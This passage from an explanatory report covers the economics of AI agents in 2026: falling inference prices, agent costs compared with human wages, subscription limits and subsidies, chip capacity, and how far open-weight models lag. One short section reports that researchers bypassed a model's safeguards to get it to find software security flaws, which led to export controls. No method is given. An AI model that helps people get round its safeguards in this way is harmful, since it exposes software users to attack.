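The last column of the table below uses Roodman and Bye's finding that prices fall fastest at first. It assumes that the rate of decline starts at 75-fold a year and slows steadily (on a logarithmic scale) to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

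| Budget per task | Wait at 13-fold a year | Wait at 5-fold a year | Wait if the fall starts fast and slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| $5 | 8 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| $1 | 15 months | 24 months | 11 months |
| $0.10 | 26 months | 42 months | 22 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in budget lead to modest differences in waiting time. A buyer with half as much money waits only about three months longer at the 13-fold rate and about five months longer at the 5-fold rate. How much the wait matters depends on the work. A student learning to program can probably wait a year without much harm, but a delay is much more serious for someone defending software against attackers who have this year's best agent.

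Recent waits have been shorter than the formula suggests. At the 13-fold rate, a buyer with 94 cents should have waited almost nine months for a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, and at the fast early rate of 75-fold, about five months. The actual wait was ten weeks. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example: on the AIME problems, models costing 10 cents caught up with models costing $1 in about three months. But these are striking cases that people picked out after the fact, and a rival may not match Fable 5.2 as quickly.

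The formula also starts from a single price, and that price may keep rising. If the frontier cost rises 3-fold a year while the price of each fixed level of performance falls 13-fold, the wait for next year's best model will be ln(3) / ln(13) years, or about five months, longer than the wait for this year's. With an 18-fold rise, it would be more than a year longer. A buyer with a fixed budget would keep getting better agents but fall further and further behind the best.

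### Do the falls carry over to agent work?

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure comes from mathematics, science and games, where answers are easy to check. Agent work involves many steps, long prompts and results that are hard to judge. The waiting times above apply that 13-fold rate to the price of a task that is mostly agent work, so they could be badly wrong.

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct estimate for agents, using SWE-bench Verified, but it is too imprecise to show whether prices fell. From 13 data points, they estimated that prices fell 4.7-fold per year, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.68 to 32. A factor of 1 would mean no change, and 0.68 would mean that prices rose by almost half each year. When they included all models, not only those with the best combination of score and price, the central estimate was 1.6.

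That estimate also leaves out the fall in cached-read prices, one of the main ways agents have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached reads, so they used the latest ones throughout. Since September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have cut these prices by more than their other prices. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI lowered input and output prices by 20%, but cached reads by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. If storing text still costs 25% more than ordinary input, the hypothetical 50-step task now costs $5.96, compared with $9.90 on GPT-6 Astra. That is a fall of 40%, twice the cut in input and output prices. Cheaper cached reads would barely change the cost of running a benchmark of single exam questions, because the model has almost nothing to re-read.

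Long agent tasks make up much of the Intelligence Index, so its results give some reason to think that agent work is getting cheaper at a similar speed. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July. GPT-6.1 Sol followed at the end of September, scoring five points higher and costing 64% less per task. That is close to the fall of 66% per quarter that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached levels of performance. This comparison covers one company's line of models during a period of strong competition, so it would be a mistake to expect the same fall every quarter.

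Agents with the same score on the index can still differ in how useful they are for a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra overall, but on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents it scores three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already two points behind GPT-6 Astra in September. Most of the drop comes from a test of answering questions about software, where GPT-6.2 Sol more often leaves out key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra showed no improvement on the coding index. A programmer who needs an agent as good as GPT-6 Astra at coding may therefore not be able to get the 85% saving yet.

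The cost of finished work almost certainly falls more slowly than the cost of inference. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, who goes by Mira, made this point about retries, automatic checks and the person who has to approve the result. Checking and approval don't get 13 times cheaper in a year. With a $20 check on each attempt, the strong agent from the earlier example cost $50 per success. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, the agent's inference cost per attempt drops from $25 to $1.92, but each success still costs about $24.

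## Are the best agents cheap compared with human labour?

When an AI agent succeeds at a software task near the limit of its ability, its inference costs around 3% of a skilled person's pay for the same work. That estimate comes from a 2026 reanalysis of data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The reanalysis was a reply to Toby Ord, who had argued in December 2025 that the best agents were getting more expensive per hour of human work they replace, and that some already cost as much as people. Access depends on users' incomes as well as the agents' costs, because 3% of an American engineer's pay is a large share of what many other people earn.

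### Ord's hourly cost

METR rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of two hours. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and people often extend the trend to predict when agents will be able to do a day's or a week's work. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out that the trend leaves out cost. If time horizons triple every year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the cost of agents relative to human labour stays the same. If the cost grows faster than that, each new record is less practical than the last, and Ord compares such records to Formula 1 racing.

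He defined an agent's hourly cost as

hourly cost = cost of a task at the time horizon / length of the time horizon

Task length is measured by how long a human would take. If an agent costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, it costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR runs agents until they stop improving, and sometimes far past that point. He worked instead from a METR chart of how each agent's time horizon grows with the budget per task. People's results form a nearly straight line on it, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten. Ord picked out two points on each curve:

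- At the sweet spot, the hourly cost is at its lowest. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1, and the sweet spot is where one of those lines just touches the curve.
- At the saturation point, the slope has fallen to 1/10. Spending 10% more then extends the time horizon by only 1%.

The table shows the figures he read off the chart.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
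|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

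Ord acknowledged weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covered only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. METR seems to have estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older model, so the real costs of the two newer models could have been several times lower. Some curves jumped at the end because the agent didn't submit its answer until the budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to tell where the plateau began. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a forum discussion in February, Ord described his result as only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". He still expected inference costs to limit who could afford the models.

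### Pricing each task separately

The 2026 reply used the costs of individual tasks instead of the curves. It calculated a cost ratio, which is an agent's inference cost for a task divided by the cost of paying a human to do it. For each model, it took the median ratio across successful runs on tasks roughly 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's time horizon. This median was about 3% for the newest models in the data and showed no upward trend, even though time horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

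They also tested what happens if a company caps its spending at a set fraction of the human cost. For each model, they estimated the longest task it had at least a 50% chance of completing within the cap. This length doubled about every three months, both with no cap and with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 per hour of work at Ord's $120 rate. Some models dropped out under the tighter caps, but enough recent ones remained to maintain the growth rate.

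The two analyses disagree so sharply mainly because of what "budget" means on METR's chart. The budget is the most an agent may spend on any single task, while the time horizon is one number fitted to the results on all tasks. Suppose an agent does two-hour tasks for $2 each and some eight-hour tasks for $40 each. With a budget of $5, every eight-hour task counts as a failure, and the fitted horizon might be 1.5 hours. Raising the budget to $40 adds the successes on eight-hour tasks and might lift the horizon to two hours. Ord's method then divides $40 by two hours and gets $20 an hour, although the agent still does two-hour tasks for $1 an hour.

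GPT-5's results fit this pattern. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending cap of over $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Across models, the reply calculates that Ord's method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. These factors don't apply exactly to Ord's published figures, because the calculation used the budget needed to reach 95% of a model's full horizon, a simpler measure than his saturation point. The reply raises a similar error in the sweet spots only as a suspicion. But if the error really varies sevenfold between models, it could easily create a false trend.

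Ord's figures may still be useful to a person with little money, because someone who wants everything GPT-5 can do has to be able to pay for the occasional very expensive task, even if most tasks cost a dollar or two.

The reply counts only successful runs, which may make its ratios too low because an agent probably succeeds more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Adding the failed runs raised the median ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures cost a lot, but hardly changed them for most other models. Ratios also stayed well below 1 on shorter tasks that models completed 80% of the time. Selection therefore doesn't seem to explain the low ratios, but because half of all attempts fail at the time horizon, 3% is closer to the cost of an attempt than to the cost of a finished task.

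The costs are estimates. For most models, METR's data give only the total tokens in each run, so the author multiplied this by the average of the input and output prices. This assumes that agents read and write equal amounts, but coding agents mostly re-read cached text, which is cheap. Some of the prices were also too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost twice as much on the marketplace the author used as it did from Anthropic. Still, the estimates roughly matched the few exact costs that METR had recorded, and if they are wrong by a factor of two, the ratio is still only 1.5% to 6%.

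The 3% cannot be assumed to hold for work in general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success. Agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Longer tasks or more spending per hour?

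An agent can cost more to run because it takes on longer tasks or because it spends more on the same amount of work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only the second makes agents less competitive with people, since a person also charges more for a longer job. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing longer tasks at a steady fraction of human cost, though he illustrated this with invented data.

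Ord replied that even when a new model beats an old one at every budget, its sweet spot can still have a higher hourly cost. Greenblatt then objected that METR got its chart's results for small budgets by cutting off runs that had much larger budgets. An agent with a large budget isn't pushed to finish quickly, so it looks worse at $1 than an agent told it has only $1 to spend. Ord agreed that this was a good point. He also commented on a draft of the cost-ratio reply.

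The reply has better evidence on whether hourly costs have risen. It covers more models, including newer ones, and bases its costs on tasks that agents completed. Ord also later called his own trend weak.

Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that Ord's cost analysis included only models that were state of the art at release, and so missed the later fall in prices. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at around a third of the cost. If costs fell 5- to 10-fold each year, which is Epoch AI's very rough estimate, o3's cost of $350 an hour would drop below the human cost of $120 an hour in six to eight months.

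Ord's essay allowed for such a wait, so the two are compatible. Epoch AI also warned that the fall could slow. Much of the fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. There is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

### Where people are still cheaper

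Agents can be much cheaper than people on small jobs and more expensive on large ones. METR (2026) measured the point at which agents stop being cheaper on one research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. People seemed to need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which METR priced at $2,500 by assuming a wage of $150 an hour.

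METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. It defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same gain. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was $0. GPT-5.5's was $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300. At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made the training about 4% faster, while Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain.

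Running the agent again wouldn't necessarily help. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they have less left to find on a second run. People kept finding new improvements at a fairly steady cost.

These results are consistent with the 3% figure because the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's can vary. In a survey of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) notes that the ratio is the same at every level of performance only if the agent's cost curve differs from the human one by a constant factor in cost. Agents' curves usually flatten sooner, so the same agent can be far cheaper than a person on work that is easy for it and more expensive on work at its limit.

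The speedrun figures are rough, and most of the agents' spending went on computing time for experiments. They are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all released by late July, and stronger models have followed. METR measured agents working alone, whereas a person who hands the agent only the parts it does well might get more for the money than either would separately.

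### Cheap compared with whose wages?

At a wage of $120 an hour, a cost ratio of 3% means an agent does an hour's worth of human work for $3.60. An American software company could easily afford this. But token prices don't adjust to local pay, so for an employer who could hire a person for $5 an hour, the same inference would cost 72% of that wage.

Failed attempts can wipe out the rest of the saving. Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need. Its chance of success is then 50% on a task as long as its time horizon, 25% on one twice as long, and 0.5^*k* on one *k* times as long. If every attempt costs $3.60 per human hour and the user retries until one succeeds, the expected cost is

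$3.60 × 2^*k* per human hour

The agent is cheaper than a person as long as this is below the wage. The table assumes that checking the work is free.

| Hourly wage | Cost of one attempt, as a share of the wage | Cost per success at the time horizon, as a share of the wage | Longest task on which the agent is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 3% | 6% | 5.1 × time horizon |
| $40 | 9% | 18% | 3.5 × time horizon |
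| $15 | 24% | 48% | 2.1 × time horizon |
| $5 | 72% | 144% | 0.5 × time horizon |

A company that pays workers $120 an hour can profitably use the agent on tasks five times as long as the agent's time horizon. For an employer who pays $5 an hour, hiring a person is better for any task longer than about half the horizon. In the February discussion, Ord accepted newer work by Gus Hamilton suggesting that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. A declining failure rate would raise the first three limits in the last column and lower the fourth.

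The cost of checking an agent's work depends on local wages. If an hour's worth of work takes 15 minutes to check, the American company spends $30 on checking and $3.60 on inference, so a cut in token prices makes little difference to its total cost. The other employer spends $1.25 on checking and $3.60 on inference, so the same cut would reduce its total cost by a much larger share.

METR's speedrun results are just as sensitive to wages. In case the problem was easier than it had assumed, METR repeated its calculation with human labour costing $1,000 per 1% gain. This reduced Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon from $3,300 to $120. A wage of $62.50 an hour would have the same effect.

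Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol are among the most capable agents of late 2026. The average Intelligence Index task with Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort costs as much as 13 minutes of work at $120 an hour, or more than five hours at $5 an hour. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the average task costs as much as 11 minutes of work at $5 an hour.

Volunteers and students usually have no wage bill that an agent could cut. A volunteer who gives an agent ten hours' worth of work a week at $3.60 an hour would spend about $1,900 a year. The time saved may be worth far more than that, but it doesn't give the volunteer any money to pay for the agent.

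Wages can also be a poor measure of what work is worth. In the discussion with Ord, Ben West doubted that a task twice as long is exactly twice as valuable. A volunteer who fixes a security flaw in widely used software may do far more good than any hourly rate would reflect, but the volunteer pays for the agent while the software's users get the benefit.

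## How do subscriptions, subsidies and rate limits decide who can run agents?

Consumers and small businesses mostly pay for AI through flat monthly plans, typically $20 to $200, with usage limits. Heavy users can get the strongest agents this way for less than a tenth of the list price. For people without an employer to cover their bills, access therefore depends more on the plan's limits than on the price per token.

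### Why a flat price needs a cap

Suppose a company sells a $200-a-month plan to 100 people. Ninety of them use $50 of computing a month each, and the other ten run agents day and night and use $2,000 each. (These numbers are invented.) The company takes in $20,000 a month and spends $24,500, so it loses an average of $45 per subscriber.

Raising the price to $245 might make things worse. If half the light users left, the average cost for the 55 people who stayed would be about $405, and the next increase would drive out more light users.

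A cap avoids this. If nobody can use more than $1,000 of computing, the average cost falls to $145 and the company earns $55 per subscriber. Heavy users lose half of their usage but still get $800 more computing than they pay for. Light users cover the difference, because each pays $150 more than their computing costs.

The light users may still be no worse off than without a plan. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that serving a model costs about a quarter of its list price. At that rate, a light user's $50 of computing would cost $200 by the token, the same as the plan. A heavy user would pay $4,000 by the token for the $1,000 of computing above the cap.

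Real usage is probably at least as uneven. According to longform.social, Anthropic put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 a day for a professional developer, with 90% of team users below $12. Over 21 working days, $12 a day comes to about $250. *'The math doesn't work'* in Tom's Guide reports a June 2026 SemiAnalysis finding that a $200 Claude plan pushed to its limit gave nearly $8,000 of usage at list prices, more than 30 times that $250.

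Agents widen the gap between light and heavy users because a single coding agent can make thousands of requests (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026).

### The main plans in late 2026

| Plan | Monthly price | Usage caps | Access to the company's top models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | Five-hour and weekly | Fable, through pay-as-you-go credits |
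| Claude Max | $100 | Five-hour and weekly | Fable, for up to half of the weekly limit |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Weekly, plus five-hour for unverified accounts | Fable, for up to half of the weekly limit |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Five-hour and weekly | GPT-6 Astra (October) |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100 or $200 | Weekly | GPT-6 Astra (October) |

The Fable rules come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 on your plan*. Fable also uses up the weekly allowance faster than other Claude models. Subscribers who reach a limit can wait for it to reset or buy usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

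A five-hour cap is a particular problem for agents because one left to work overnight can hit the cap and stop, even if its owner has used little of the weekly allowance. Anthropic dropped this cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan at the end of October, when it also renamed its two higher plans Max and Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that prices and weekly limits stayed the same.

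Anthropic loosened several other limits during the year. On 6 May it stopped reducing Claude Code allowances at busy times of day for Pro and Max subscribers and doubled the five-hour limits, according to Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)* (2026), which links the changes to a deal with SpaceX for more than 300 megawatts of computing. Anthropic also raised weekly Claude Code limits by 50% from 13 May to 19 July, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).

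In late September, OpenAI halved the tokens in its $200 plan, then its most generous, and added a $500 tier with a faster mode, Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI*. Existing subscribers kept their old limits until 29 October. The $500 tier gives only about 21% more use of GPT-6 Astra than the $200 plan did before the cut.

Businesses can buy flat-rate seats or pay for what they use. On Anthropic's Team plans, premium seats include Fable on the same terms as Max, while standard seats moved to usage credits in July. Large customers can also negotiate discounts. Parekh reports that Anthropic ends these as soon as a customer reaches its cap, while OpenAI phases them out more gradually.

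Some providers have moved parts of their flat plans closer to metered billing. *The Subsidy Era*, a slide deck by @kamilkrauspe (2026), says that Google replaced quotas with credits in Antigravity, its coding product, in March, and that OpenAI began counting Codex use by the token instead of by the message on 2 April. Counting messages favours agents, because one message can start hours of work.

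Later in April, Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from its $20 plan. It said the test covered only 2% of new sign-ups, but it had changed its public pages for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, reports that Anthropic then restored the pages, though the test may have continued.

### Rules for other companies' agents

A subscription also restricts which software subscribers can use with it. In early April 2026, Anthropic barred subscribers from using their plans to run outside agents such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. *Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools.

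Anthropic partly reversed this in May. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* describes a plan to allow outside agents again but charge their use to a separate monthly credit. According to Zed, which makes a code editor, the credit would have been $20, $100 or $200, depending on the subscription, with further use billed at standard token prices. By SemiAnalysis's June figures, a subscriber who used up a $200 plan through OpenClaw would have gone from about $8,000 of usage to $200.

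The new credit was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic paused the change that day. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that outside apps still draw on the ordinary plan limits. Scripts that call Claude Code without a person at the keyboard also draw on those limits, which matters to students and independent researchers who run the same experiment hundreds of times. On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly credits for metered use to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.

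Google clarified its own rules on 1 December. According to IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity为所有用户重置Gemini额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用AGY* (2026), a report in Chinese, developers may call Antigravity's agent from other agent software if they don't modify it. They may not use it only to give another agent access to the underlying model, or share or resell a personal allowance. Users who break the rules can lose access to Antigravity but keep their other Google services.

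### How much usage a plan buys

Subscribers can't easily tell how much usage they are buying, because the meter shows only a percentage. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) measured it for SemiAnalysis in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*. They sent each model repeated prompts made up almost entirely of one kind of token, such as cached input or output, and watched how far the meter moved. They then calculated what the same usage would cost at list prices.

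The answer depends on the model and the kind of work, because a plan doesn't weigh tokens in the same proportions as the price list. Parekh reports these results for October:

- A $200 Claude plan buys about $2,485 of Fable 5.1, or $12 of usage per dollar. This is only the half of the plan that subscribers may spend on Fable.
- A $200 ChatGPT plan buys about $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra, or $14 per dollar.
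- For everyday work, a Claude plan buys about five times as much Opus 5.5 as a ChatGPT plan buys of GPT-6.1 Sol, measured at list prices.

Anthropic gives the same value per dollar at every tier. OpenAI's $200 plan used to give about twice as much per dollar as its $100 plan. Since the September cut, its $100, $200 and $500 plans have all given the same number of tokens per dollar.

These dollar values are a poor guide to how plan allowances change over time. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, the dollar value of its plans fell, although subscribers could still use the same number of tokens. Anthropic also cut its Opus prices with Opus 5.5, but it raised the Opus allowance by about 20% on Max and 50% on Pro.

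Subscriptions can greatly reduce the cost per task. In October, an average Intelligence Index task cost $13.04 with Fable 5.1 at list prices. If those tasks used up the allowance at the same rate as SemiAnalysis's test workload, the $200 plan would cover about 190 of them a month, at $1.05 each. On the same assumption, the equivalent for Astra would be about 460 tasks at 43 cents each, compared with $6.24 at list prices.

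Very few subscribers get the full benefit of their plan, because that requires using up the allowance every week. Someone who runs ten Fable tasks a month on a $200 plan pays $20 for each and would do better to buy tokens instead.

### Are the prices subsidised?

Metered prices probably aren't subsidized, if a subsidy means selling tokens for less than they cost to serve. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving costs a quarter of list price, which implies a gross margin of about 75%. Arize also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which reported in March 2025 that its revenue would be about 6.5 times its serving costs if every user paid full price. Its actual revenue was lower because most of its usage was free or discounted.

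Flat-price plans subsidise heavy users. If serving usage costs a quarter of list price, a subscriber who uses a full allowance worth $8,000 at list price would cost the company about $2,000. A company that charges $200 for that plan breaks even when subscribers use 10% of their allowance on average. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports the following June estimates from SemiAnalysis.

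| Company | Break-even use on the $20 and $100 plans | Break-even use on the $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 11.4% | 5.7% |

The plans can still make money overall if average use stays below these levels, because light users pay for heavy ones. Outsiders don't know the actual averages, but Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue and can take up over 40% of its inference computing. At those shares, a dollar of subscription revenue uses six times as much computing as a dollar from other customers.

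A company can make money on the tokens it sells and still lose money overall, because it also has to pay for training, research and salaries. Suppose it sells $100 of tokens that cost $25 to serve, and spends $90 on training. It loses $15, but the $75 it makes on the tokens helps pay for the training. It could stop losing money by spending less on training, without raising prices.

Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That headline figure is misleading because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. The operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

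Less is known about OpenAI. Arize cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Both figures include subscriptions, so the margin on metered use was probably higher. Most of the heavy agent use described here came after 2025.

When chips are scarce, a subscriber also costs the company more than the computing they use. As Parekh notes, every token that goes to a subsidised plan is one the company can't sell at the metered price. If other customers are waiting to buy, a heavy subscriber may cost Anthropic $2,000 in computing but up to $8,000 in lost sales.

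### What would happen if the subsidies ended?

Heavy individual users would lose most. The table uses October's figures to show how many average Intelligence Index tasks $200 a month would buy. The middle column assumes that the company charges only its serving cost, taken to be a quarter of list price.

| Model | On the $200 plan | At serving cost | At list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 190 | 61 | 15 |
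| GPT-6 Astra | 460 | 130 | 32 |

Without the subsidy, a volunteer who gets 190 tasks a month out of a plan could afford only 15 at list price. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the same money would buy 190 tasks again in about a year. If it falls 5-fold a year, that would take about 19 months.

Companies that already pay by the token wouldn't see their bills rise. They might even benefit, because providers would have more computing left to sell them. Metered billing has its own risks, though. Axios reports that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their token budgets for the year by May.

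The companies seem unlikely to end subsidies suddenly while they compete for subscribers. Megalaa and colleagues regard the subscription plans as marketing. They credit part of a recent surge in Codex use to OpenAI's habit of resetting everyone's usage meter to zero, and say this pressure repeatedly forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts.

Companies can also reduce the subsidy by keeping their newest models out of the cheaper plans. Anthropic's treatment of Fable fits this approach. PulseAugur's *AI Subscription Plans More Generous Than Believed, Analysis Finds* quotes SemiAnalysis's view that openly cutting the subsidy causes a public backlash, and that falling costs will soon make it profitable to serve a model as good as Opus 4.8 for $20 a month. Under this approach, people on $20 plans would have to wait for each new generation or pay for it by the token.

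### Rationing without a price change

A provider can also cut what subscribers get without changing the monthly price. In November 2026, the developer mascarenhas reported in *agy acp --agent &lt;custom-agent&gt; consumes 4x Gemini quota per token* that a new version of Antigravity's command-line program charged custom agents four times as much quota per token as the previous version. People running custom agents effectively lost three quarters of their allowance. Google reversed the change on 30 November.

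The next day, Google reset the quotas of all Antigravity users. EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't give the size of the new allowance. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan then complained of another, unannounced drop, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*.

Such changes are hard to prove from outside the company. Megalaa and colleagues point out that a company can quietly change a plan's limits by altering how much of the allowance each type of token uses. Subscribers may notice only that their agents stop earlier than before. Someone who plans a month of work around a flat-rate plan can't be sure how much of that work the plan will cover.

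Google also removed Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Antigravity on 1 December. IT之家 reports that Google wanted to simplify the menu and give more computing power to Gemini 4 Neon, which more people used. The change may give Neon's users better service, but people who preferred the other two have to go elsewhere for them.

Providers also ration speed, openly and by price. A chip usually works on many customers' requests at once. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* explains that a provider can produce faster output by handling fewer requests together, but the chip then serves fewer customers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for output 2.5 times as fast. For Fable 5.2, it charges double the normal price. In fast mode, the average Intelligence Index task at max effort would take about 18 minutes instead of 44 and cost up to $53.

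### Why Fable 5 became unavailable in June

Claude Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026 because the US government placed it under export controls. The order came on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

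The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to find security flaws in software. During the suspension, no customer could get access by paying more. Anthropic added a stronger filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

Anthropic had separately planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions on 23 June because it expected more demand than it could serve (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). People who paid by the token would have kept access. When the model returned in July, Anthropic included it in paid plans for up to half of the weekly limit, at first only until 7 July. According to Mehta's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), this second restriction was the company's own decision.

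Anthropic then extended the deadline to 19 July. According to its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026), Pro subscribers and users with standard Team seats had to pay for Fable by use after that date, with a one-time credit. Max subscribers and users with premium seats kept it in their plans. Android Authority puts the credit at $100 and reports that Anthropic blamed unexpectedly high demand. The shortage therefore mainly affected people on cheaper plans.

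### How many agents can the available chips run?

In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by mid-2026 could run 4.6 times as many agents as those sold by mid-2025, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. It expects the growth to slow.

The number of tasks providers can run grows more slowly than their capacity, because the strongest agents use more tokens. Fable 5.2 appears to use about 2.5 times as many tokens per task as Fable 5.1. If every agent's use grew by that much in a year, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity would allow only 1.8 times as many tasks. If demand grew faster than that, providers would have to keep strict limits.

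The choice of model makes an even larger difference. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) summarises an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li of how many agents could run at once on the AI chips shipped through 2027. The chips could run 30 to 170 million agents using frontier models. For Claude Fable 5 alone, the range is 30 to 60 million, or about one agent for every 140 to 270 people in the world. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, or about one for every four people.

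These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and Stewart notes that nobody knows whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. Still, they suggest that flat plans could give almost everyone a cheap agent long before they could offer the strongest agents to everyone.

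## Can cheaper and open-weight models stand in for the strongest ones?

Cheaper models can replace the strongest ones on many ordinary jobs, but they fail far more often on very long tasks and scientific work. Many cheaper models are open-weight, whereas Claude and GPT are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323, which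 Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights on 4 November. Earlier models had similar lags at release, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so there is no clear sign that the gap is closing. Dborin had forecast in *Prediction* that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement.

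Other estimates are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. For cybersecurity, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

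### Why months and points tell different stories

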